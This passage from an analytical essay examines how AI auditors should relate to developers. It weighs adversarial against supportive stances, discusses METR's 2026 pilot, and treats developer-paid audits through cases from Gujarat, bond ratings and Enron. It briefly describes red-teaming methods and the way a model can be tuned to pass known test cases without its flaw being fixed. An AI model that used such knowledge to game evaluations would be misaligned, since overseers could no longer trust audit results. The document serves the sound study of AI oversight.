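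The comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the public criticism made the companies act. The first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows whether they had improved too. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows about such a test can change a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. In addition, Buolamwini was helping to measure the effect of her own audit.

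*Gender Shades* may also have changed what other testers looked for. Raji and colleagues write that before it appeared, the American government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition products but had not measured how results differed between demographic groups. When it did, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. A neutral tester can therefore be careful and still fail to test for something important. Raji co-wrote the sequel to *Gender Shades*, so she is not neutral about its importance.

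The audit of pymetrics was cooperative. The company asks job applicants to play computer games and uses the results to recommend candidates to employers. It said that its models satisfied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often. If a model selects 50 of every 100 men, it should select at least 40 of every 100 women. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and data to check whether it applied the rule and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get round it. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), they concluded, with minor reservations, that the system did what the company claimed.

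pymetrics paid for the work. The researchers disclosed this and set out the safeguards they had agreed with the company, including their freedom to publish an unfavourable result. Their stance was close to neutral, since they tested a stated claim against a stated criterion and could have found either way. Even so, employees of pymetrics were among the co-authors of the paper, and a reader has to keep in mind which parts describe the product and which parts judge it. The question was also narrow. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule and be useless at identifying good workers, and the audit did not examine whether the games predicted performance in the job.

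HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired ORCAA, a consulting company founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA examined one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and collected concerns from people with a stake in it. This was closer to supportive work because it gave HireVue a list of concerns to address. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the report, objected that an audit of one use could not support a claim about all the company's assessments, and that ORCAA had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked HireVue for using.

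Raji and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication. The dispute doesn't show that ORCAA did its job badly. A narrow review can be useful to a client who understands its limits, and the trouble began when HireVue presented the review to people who didn't. Companies can also use an adversary's methods in their publicity. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a methodology it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had collected its photographs.

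### Red-teaming, advice and certification

Red-teaming uses adversarial methods, but whether it serves the public or the developer depends on who receives the results. Casper and colleagues write that attacks can identify problems and also help with debugging, because developers can train a model on the failures an attack produces. They describe OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a programme for outside researchers, as support for the company's internal evaluation. The American government team that attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025 tested it as an adversary, then supported OpenAI by giving it the results.

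A red team's attacks are limited by the access the developer gives it. A team that can only send requests to a model must guess which ones will cause trouble. Casper and colleagues explain that a team with access to the weights can use the model's internal calculations to search for weaknesses, or fine-tune the model to uncover harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. A neutral auditor with extensive access may therefore be more likely to expose a developer's false claim than a determined adversary with little access.

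Safety advice is supportive almost by definition, since the adviser succeeds when the developer's system improves. Certification is neutral, because a certifier checks whether a product or company meets a published requirement, as food inspectors do when they check organic producers against a federal standard. A certifier who coaches an applicant through the test has become an adviser. If a certifier finds a serious danger that the standard doesn't mention, the right decision is less clear, because a pass would be correct but could still mislead the people who rely on it.

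An auditor can combine some of these roles without reviewing its own work. It can attack a safeguard and later certify it if the developer designed the repair. It should use new tests for the certification, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. It can also certify one developer while advising another, unless both use a safeguard it helped to design. An auditor that certifies a safeguard it designed is reviewing its own work, regardless of who pays it or how harsh its tests are.

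An organization that certifies companies against a standard it wrote can fairly judge whether they meet the standard, but it is badly placed to judge whether meeting it makes anyone safe. An organization that has advised a developer on one safeguard could audit a different safeguard without reviewing its own work, but if it audited the whole company, it would have to review its own advice.

In practice, there is no sharp line between pointing out a fault and designing the remedy. The papers at issue in the Arthur Young case were of a kind that could include the auditor's suggestions for treating transactions differently for tax purposes. An evaluator embedded among the engineers will find it even harder to keep the two separate. If an engineer asks whether a new monitoring system would have caught last month's incident, the evaluator can test it and answer. But if the evaluator sketches a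 better system and the engineer builds it, someone else should assess the result, preferably someone from another organisation, since the evaluator's own colleagues would be judging a colleague's design.

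## The arguments for a challenger and for a supporter

People who want auditors to challenge AI developers usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. Developers gain from favourable findings about their systems.
2. They know more about those systems than an auditor does.
3. Serious faults stay hidden unless somebody gains by finding them.
4. So somebody other than the developer must try to refute its safety case, which is its argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

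Developers gain from good news about their models, which lets them release a model sooner and reassures their customers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, write that commercial priorities often constrain a company's assessments of its own models. But a developer is also harmed if it believes good news that turns out to be false, so it has a reason to look for faults privately even if it doesn't want them published.

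That reason may be too weak, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $20 million and would certainly reveal a fault that otherwise has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The delay would save everyone together an expected $100 million, but if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected saving is $10 million. It would therefore release the model at once, without anyone having lied or wanted a false report.

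Developers have a greater advantage over auditors in knowing what the company has done than in knowing how its models work. Tlaie and Farrell point out that developers themselves have limited insight into the internal workings of their models, so an outsider with a new method may learn something the engineers don't know. But the developer does know which tests it ran and which incidents it recorded. If it ran twenty tests and wrote up only the fifteen that went well, an auditor who repeated those fifteen would confirm every figure in the safety case. She would discover the problem only by asking about the other five. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, lists selective use of evidence as a common flaw in safety arguments, along with treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

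Some faults come to light without anyone looking for them, as when users find them by accident or when the break-in at Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI confined its agents. But such discoveries tend to come late, and a fault that appears only under deliberate attack will stay hidden until somebody attacks. The Forum says that adversarial testers "actively search for ways to break safety measures rather than verify their presence". It concedes that even expert teams may miss new methods, so a failed attack supports the safety case only to the extent that the attackers had the skill and time to succeed. Rewards can also lead testers to look for the wrong faults. A tester whose standing depends on how many faults she finds will look for many easy ones before she spends a month on an important one.

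If all the premises hold, somebody should attack the safety case, but it doesn't follow that the same person should tell the public whether the system is safe. A good reason to separate the two jobs is that someone who has spent six months trying to prove that a safeguard fails may find it hard to admit that it works.

### Two advocates and a judge

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known theoretical defence of this division of labour. It argues that courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither of whom has the job of finding the truth, rather than rely on one impartial investigator because it is hard to pay one person to look for evidence on both sides. The model's key assumption, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), is that the decision maker can see the evidence but cannot write a contract that depends on it, because nobody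 else could verify what the investigator found. The investigator's pay can therefore depend only on the decision.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to loosen the restrictions on an AI model, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence that the restrictions are needlessly strict, that they are too weak, or both. The regulator changes them if it sees evidence on one side only. If it sees evidence on both sides or neither, it leaves them alone. Suppose also that a search for either kind of evidence costs an investigator 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding something, independently of the other search.

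The first case is a single investigator who is paid whenever the restrictions change. Searching on one side gives a 40 per cent chance of a change, and searching on both raises it to only 48 per cent, because a discovery on one side can cancel a discovery on the other. Each search costs her 10, so the payment has to reach 125 (10 divided by 0.08) before the second search is worth doing. She then expects to receive 60 for work that cost her 20. If each search had a 50 per cent chance of success or better, no payment of this kind would persuade her to do both. Paying her when nothing changes would be worse still, since she could earn that money without searching.

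Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates, and pays one if it loosens the restrictions and the other if it tightens them. An advocate who does nothing has no chance of being right about her own side, and one who searches has a 24 per cent chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6). A payment of about 42 is enough to make her search. Each advocate expects to receive 10, so the regulator gets the same evidence for 20 that would have cost it 60 from the single investigator. In symbols, if x is the chance that a search succeeds and K is its cost, the payment must be

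single investigator: K / [x(1 − 2x)]

each advocate: K / [x(1 − x)]

The result depends heavily on the assumption about pay. If the regulator could pay 25 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would carry out both searches for an expected 20, and the advantage of hiring advocates would disappear. Paying this way is possible for some faults in AI systems. For example, anyone can check instructions that reliably defeat a safeguard by running them again. The model fits better when a finding is much harder to verify, such as a finding that managers dismiss warnings. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that pay for information and gives a separate reason to prefer advocates: partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

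In the basic model, an advocate looks only for evidence on her own side, so she never finds anything she would want to hide. The single investigator would find evidence on both sides 16 per cent of the time, and if the model allowed concealment, she could then earn her 125 by hiding either half. Advocates who test real AI systems face the same temptation, because one test can produce evidence for either side. A red team that tries 1,000 attacks and succeeds with two has learned about both the safeguard's strength and its weakness, but may report only the two successes. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts in this position, who decide how much to spend on information and can then hide what they find. One of its examples is drug companies, which choose among costly clinical trials.

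Hidden evidence does less damage if the decision maker is suspicious. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts in which interested parties can conceal information but cannot forge it. A sophisticated decision maker understands their motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. An unsophisticated one knows only what others tell her, so she benefits from hearing parties with opposed interests. Most people are closer to the unsophisticated decision maker, since they don't know which tests a developer could have run.

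The order of work also matters, according to Beniers and colleagues. If two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other can at best get a draw. She gives up unless the decision maker also pays for draws, and she can sometimes collect that payment without working. The decision maker spends less by letting one side present its evidence first and then paying the other for overturning it. Governments do something similar when a spending ministry justifies its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Taking turns either slows the decision or reduces the searching done in the time available. An AI audit could follow the same order, with the developer submitting its safety case before the challenger begins.

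In the comparison with a court, the developer is an advocate for its own system, with far more money and information than any opponent. A challenger who gains when the safety case fails is also an advocate, so she is not an independent auditor. An adversarial audit therefore needs a judge with no stake in the outcome. Most AI audits lack one at present, because the developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model.

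### What a friendly auditor can learn

Some people prefer a supportive auditor because auditors depend on the developer's staff. They argue that staff speak more freely to someone who is trying to help, that the company gives a supportive auditor more access, and that its engineers are quicker to fix the problems she finds. They say a hostile auditor will receive only what the lawyers have approved.

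The best evidence that people speak more frankly to a friendly auditor comes from government inspectors. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on John Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mining, nursing homes and other industries. Friendly inspectors got a good deal of information, while those who acted like tough law enforcers got little. At nearly every nursing home inspection in the United States and Australia, a member of staff gave the inspector a useful tip. At the mines, a safety director might take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for an improvement, and show him the files. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety researcher telling an embedded evaluator to ask for a particular memo that had been ignored.

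However, the mine's safety director confided in the inspector because the inspector could make head office spend the money. Ayres and Braithwaite add that people inform on others partly because they fear punishment themselves and expect an agency to go easier on those who cooperate. An agency that never punished anyone could not offer that leniency. The inspectors' friendliness worked together with their power, which few auditors of AI developers have. An evaluator who can only pass on suggestions may hear plenty of gossip but be of little use to an employee who wants a problem fixed.

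Friendly relations can also secure access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", so an evaluator who wants more needs either goodwill or a legal right. Tlaie and Farrell give the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms and gives the auditors access to source code and relevant data. An auditor with such a right would not need the company's goodwill to get access, but might still need a friendly engineer to point out which documents to read.

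The claim about faster repairs is strongest before a system is finished. According to the Forum, outsiders' reviews of testing methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. An adviser who sees a half-built monitoring system can point out a gap before anyone relies on it, whereas an auditor who arrives after release can only report it. The advantage is less clear once the product is on sale. The companies that *Gender Shades* publicly criticised had much lower error rates when the researchers retested their products, even though nobody had advised them.

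Hostility can make people less forthcoming. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a game of cat and mouse in which firms look for loopholes and the government writes ever more specific rules to close them. Inspectors end up recording simple, visible violations and neglecting the underlying problems. They remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. If an evaluator known for hostility asked a developer for all its "safety incidents", the developer's lawyers might define the term so narrowly that it could truthfully report none.

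But this evidence is about the threat of punishment and the manner of the people making it. One nursing home administrator complained of inspectors who "treat you as if you are doing something wrong". An auditor can be courteous to engineers while trying as hard as she can to break their safeguard, and engineers whose job is to attack their colleagues' code may not take it personally. An audit of a company's conduct sometimes requires questioning whether someone has told the truth, and it is harder to stay on good terms while doing that.

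### METR's account of its working relationships

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes how good relations with developers affected METR's own work as an evaluator. In the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it reasons), and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a report on all four in May 2026. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

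METR says the process gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier external evaluations. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This supports the view that a cooperative evaluator can get a great deal of access and independence, although nobody knows what a less accommodating one would have got.

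METR also says that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without any public notice. METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

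When companies can leave silently, it is hard to generalise from those that remain. Suppose six companies had joined such a pilot and the two with the worst results had left. Readers would have seen an accurate report on the other four and mistaken it for a report on all the companies METR had examined. The option to leave silently may also affect what an evaluator writes about the companies that stay, because the evaluator has a reason not to provoke them until they approve the use of their information.

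The omitted claims are less worrying than they sound, because they had to be both weakly supported and marginal, and a careful editor would have cut many of them from any report. They would be a problem if METR would have kept a flattering claim with equally weak support, since small decisions that each seem reasonable could then make the whole report too favourable. The redactions call for a similar judgement. METR mentioned them only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was subjective, and they removed some colourful details that supported its key claims.

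METR says, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." It calls the pilot an excellent step forward, but also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. Because METR is judging its own work, its admission of these limits is more credible than its assurance that the conclusions hold. All the concessions favoured the companies, so readers can be fairly confident in the criticisms that remain, but the absence of other criticisms is weak evidence that there were no other problems.

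### Real and assigned dissent

If an auditor and a developer's staff get on too well, the developer or the auditor could appoint someone to disagree with them. Psychologists have tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that the researchers had written but that seemed to come from other members of her group. Two members agreed with her that the compensation should be low. In some groups a third member argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

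When the participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, whereas those who had faced sincere dissent reconsidered more. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). They varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and, if so, whether it matched the position he defended. The sincere dissenter did better than any of the devil's advocates. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that a sincere challenge to a majority frees other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

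These findings count against auditors who raise objections only because their contract tells them to. Engineers who know that an auditor is required to object may prepare replies and learn nothing. But the experiments measured how other people thought, whereas an auditor often needs to discover a fact. If a tester gets a model to give instructions for a cyberattack, the instructions work whether or not she sincerely expected to find them. Sincerity matters more when the auditor has to persuade people that the reasoning in a safety case is weak, because she may have no demonstration.

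Sincere dissenters are also harder to recruit fairly, because the developer must choose someone who already doubts its claims and who may judge the evidence too harshly. A sincere dissenter does not have to be combative. MacBride (2015) reports the research of Lindred Greer of Stanford, who recommends a constructive dissenter who points out a team's weaknesses so carefully that the others may not see it as a conflict. Greer calls this person a devil's advocate, a term Nemeth uses differently.

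### Separate bodies for advice and judgement

One way to get the benefits of both stances is to have one organisation advise the developer and another judge the result. The adviser can be friendly, since nobody outside the company relies on its opinion. The judge has no designs of its own to defend and, if someone other than the developer controls its appointment, no need to stay popular with the engineers.

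Advising and judging also happen at different times. The Frontier Model Forum describes early reviews of testing methods, which suit an adviser. Open-ended assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods, suit a judge, and the Forum says they are most valuable for models that are close to release or already in use. However, the Forum doesn't insist that separate organisations do the two jobs, and it recommends repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers even when the reviewer is assessing the whole argument for safety.

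A strict separation would waste much of what the adviser learns. After six months inside the company she knows which safeguards worry the engineers, while the judge has to start from nothing. But if the adviser must tell the judge everything, the staff will soon treat her as a second judge and stop confiding in her. A reasonable compromise would be for her to give the judge a list of the faults she reported and what the developer did about each one, without saying who told her. Staff would lose some privacy, but the judge could check whether the repairs had worked.

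The judge needs tests the adviser has never seen, because an adviser who knew them could coach the developer to pass. The arrangement also requires twice as many experts, in a field that has few.

In its pilot, METR did both jobs itself and told each company privately what it had found before telling the public. This saved effort and let METR use everything it had learned. But the people who had to decide whether to contest a company's redaction also needed that company's cooperation next time.

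### Starting friendly and escalating

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that inspectors change their stance over time, an approach they call responsive regulation. An inspector starts by cooperating with a company, becomes tougher only if it cheats, and cooperates again once it complies. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

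Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to take advantage of the other although both would do better by cooperating. If the two sides expect to meet repeatedly, each can reward honesty and punish cheating by playing tit for tat, which means copying the other's last move. Braithwaite reached the same recommendation from his fieldwork, without assuming that companies care only about money. He met managers who wanted to do the right thing and resented being treated as crooks, and others who would exploit any inspector who trusted them. Most people had both motives at different times. An inspector who begins with trust avoids insulting conscientious managers and can still punish those who exploit that trust.

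The inspector needs a range of penalties to make this work. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange them in a pyramid that rises from persuasion through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the suspension and finally the permanent loss of a licence. Most cases should end at the bottom. A regulator whose only penalty is to close a television station will rarely dare to use it, and the station's owners know this. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) likewise argues that the success of gentle measures depends on the regulator being able and willing to impose severe ones.

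An auditor whose only sanction is to resign is in the same position as that regulator, because she is unlikely to resign over one missing document. She could prepare smaller steps. If a developer refused to hand over an incident log, she might repeat the request in writing, then record the refusal in her private report, then mention it in the published one, and finally withhold a favourable conclusion. Each step would be a little worse for the developer, which could stop the process at any point by producing the log.

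Tit for tat also requires the auditor to notice when the developer cheats. Suppose the developer gains 2 units by hiding an incident but loses 10 if the auditor finds out and responds with an adversarial audit. The developer then benefits on average from hiding the incident whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. A purely trusting auditor's chance of discovering it may never reach that level, so she would have no occasion to become tougher. She needs some adversarial checks from the start, even while relations are good, such as picking a few of the developer's statements at random and trying to disprove them.

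The strategy works badly when the auditor and the developer won't deal with each other again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail against a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator just once. METR tentatively planned to repeat its pilot in late 2026, so the developers had some reason to think about their reputation with it. But forgiveness is of little use after a mistake that nobody can undo, so an auditor checking whether thieves could copy a model's weights should begin with her toughest test.

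Auditors are also much weaker than the regulators in these examples. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* describes a later version for poor countries whose governments struggle to control powerful corporations, in which the regulator escalates through a network of allies. An AI auditor could similarly turn to insurers, large customers or a government agency, if her contract allows her to speak to them. But a developer with a right of silent exit can avoid the process by leaving as soon as the auditor stops being friendly.

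Finally, an auditor who cooperates with a developer for years may stop wanting to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that the conditions that encourage a regulator and an industry to cooperate also encourage capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. They propose giving citizens' groups a part in the process, so that someone else can see what the regulator has let pass. In an AI audit, a body representing the audit's users could receive a list of every request the developer refused and every objection the auditor dropped.

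## When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor has one more reason to stay on good terms with a developer if the developer pays her. In most industries with outside auditors, the audited company chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Money can make an auditor's conclusions too favourable even when she reports exactly what she believes, so critics of the developer-pays model needn't assume that anyone takes bribes.

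### How payment affects judgement

The power to choose an auditor is enough to bias the result, even if every auditor is honest. Take a borderline safeguard that seven out of ten honest auditors would fail. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, the safeguard would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. If the developer could sound out three auditors in private and hire one who seemed satisfied, the chance would rise to 66 per cent, assuming the auditors form their opinions independently. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Shopping also helps lenient auditors stay in business, since they win more work.

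Once hired, the auditor has future fees to think about. Suppose she makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, writing it costs her an expected $150,000. She can work this out for herself, so the developer doesn't have to threaten her. If she also sells the developer consulting services at a profit of $300,000 a year, the expected cost of the same report rises to $600,000. Consulting also lets the developer punish her discreetly, because few people will notice if it stops buying her advice, whereas dismissing her as auditor may raise questions.

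In these examples the auditor knows what she would lose by being honest. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued in 2006 that most of the damage happens without such calculation, through a process they called "moral seduction". Pressure to see things the client's way builds up gradually, and the auditor slants her conclusions without noticing. She may accept an optimistic estimate one year because it is barely defensible, and if she rejects a similar one the next year, she has to explain why she changed her mind.

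Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested part of this idea in laboratory experiments published in 2010. Participants read the same information about a company for sale and estimated its value, but some had a tie to the buyer and others to the seller. People on the seller's side gave higher values. The researchers also paid participants to give accurate private estimates, and these leaned the same way. Participants had nothing to gain by slanting the private estimates, so they had probably come to believe them. But a short exercise about an invented company leaves out the training, review by colleagues and legal liability that may restrain a professional auditor.

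The bias also appears when someone other than the audited company pays. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment on investor-paid credit ratings, in which participants' ratings leaned towards the interests of their investor client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a poor rating.

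If an auditor doesn't notice her own bias, heavier penalties for lying will do little to reduce it, because she doesn't think she is lying. Disclosure also falls short, because readers who know that a tie exists still have to guess how much to discount the report.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where the High Court introduced compulsory audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's environmental regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the rules were strict: auditors had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

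Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

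The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked about half at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
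- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers made surprise checks at some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

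Under the old system, auditors reported particulate (soot and dust) readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit at 73 per cent of plants. The engineers found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good. The table combines the results for all pollutants. Its last row is calculated from the researchers' estimates, assuming auditors never reported a reading within the limit as above it.

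| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of the auditors' favourable readings that were false | about 34% | about 8% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Over the two years of the experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant that paid it directly. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

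Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a reduction of 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's water and electricity, for plants far above the limit. Compliance with the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were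 genuine.

Nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because all the changes except the bonuses began together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues thought that some of the changes would achieve little alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from choosing lenient ones if plants could still choose their auditors. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements would still have a reason to skip them.

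Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checks and rewards for accuracy had an effect of their own. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Audit firms whose readings had recently been subject to a surprise check also became more accurate at plants that still paid them directly, perhaps because they realised someone might check there too. A developer that pays its auditors through a neutral fund and changes nothing else therefore shouldn't expect an 80 per cent improvement.

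The experiment is also a better guide to deliberate misreporting than to moral seduction. Audit firms that report differently at two plants in the same season, depending on who pays, probably do so knowingly. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can take the same reading at the same outlet a week later. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's attacks on a safeguard, but it would struggle to verify whether managers listen to warnings.

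Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in January 2015. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. According to J-PAL's summary, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and a computer picks the auditor. The regulator evidently considered it a bigger problem that plants chose their auditors than that they paid them.

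### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings resemble AI audits more closely than pollution readings do, because a rating is a judgement about how likely a borrower is to default. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until it made the same change in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out the possibility that bonds had become safer, since that would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to be generous, because it could expect a larger fee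 or the borrower's credit was weaker.

The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, though, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It interprets the rise that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of more informative ratings. Companies may tell more to an agency they have hired, and an AI developer could make the same case for paying its auditor. But an agency might learn more about every borrower and still be too generous to its best customers. Both studies could therefore be right, since Jiang and colleagues measured how high the ratings were and the 2014 paper measured how well they predicted defaults.

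Two studies from 2011 that Duflo and colleagues cite make the innocent explanation less likely. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Both teams belonged to the same agency, so differences between agencies in expertise or access can't explain the result.

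S&P and Moody's eventually settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities, which had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025). By then issuers had been paying both agencies for more than thirty years, so the method of payment can't by itself explain why the ratings failed when they did, but it is why people in AI policy keep returning to the example. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the structural mistakes of the bond-rating business, in which sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

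### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an American energy company, is the most famous failure by a paid auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after investors learned that it had hidden debts and overstated its profits. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. They conclude that "financial dependence undermines oversight".

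Andersen's case shows that a large firm with a good name can fail in this way, but not how often such failures happen or whether the consulting fees were to blame. Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose even if it had sold Enron no consulting, and many companies bought both services from their auditors without collapsing. Reynolds and Francis found no sign that the offices of the large accounting firms went easier on their biggest clients. Andersen's failure is consistent with their result, because a study of thousands of ordinary audits can easily miss a rare disaster.

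### Reputation

Defenders of the developer-pays model can point out that Andersen did not survive the scandal. They argue that an auditor sells credibility, so no single fee is worth the risk of losing it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs investor-paid ratings* sets out this argument for rating agencies, but also notes several studies in which the method of payment affected the ratings.

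The argument works only if readers are likely enough to discover a bad report. The auditor in the earlier example would lose an expected $150,000 by writing a critical report, or $600,000 if she also sells consulting. If hiding the fault would cost her $10 million in lost business when discovered, and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, her expected loss from hiding it is $500,000. That is enough to keep her honest if she only audits, but not if she also sells consulting. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the $150,000 she would lose by reporting the fault even if she only audits.

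Investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults, but people who rely on an AI audit may wait much longer to learn whether it was right. An auditor might wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, and years might pass before anyone tried to use it for that. By then the developer would probably have changed the model several times, and the auditor could say her conclusion was correct when she wrote it.

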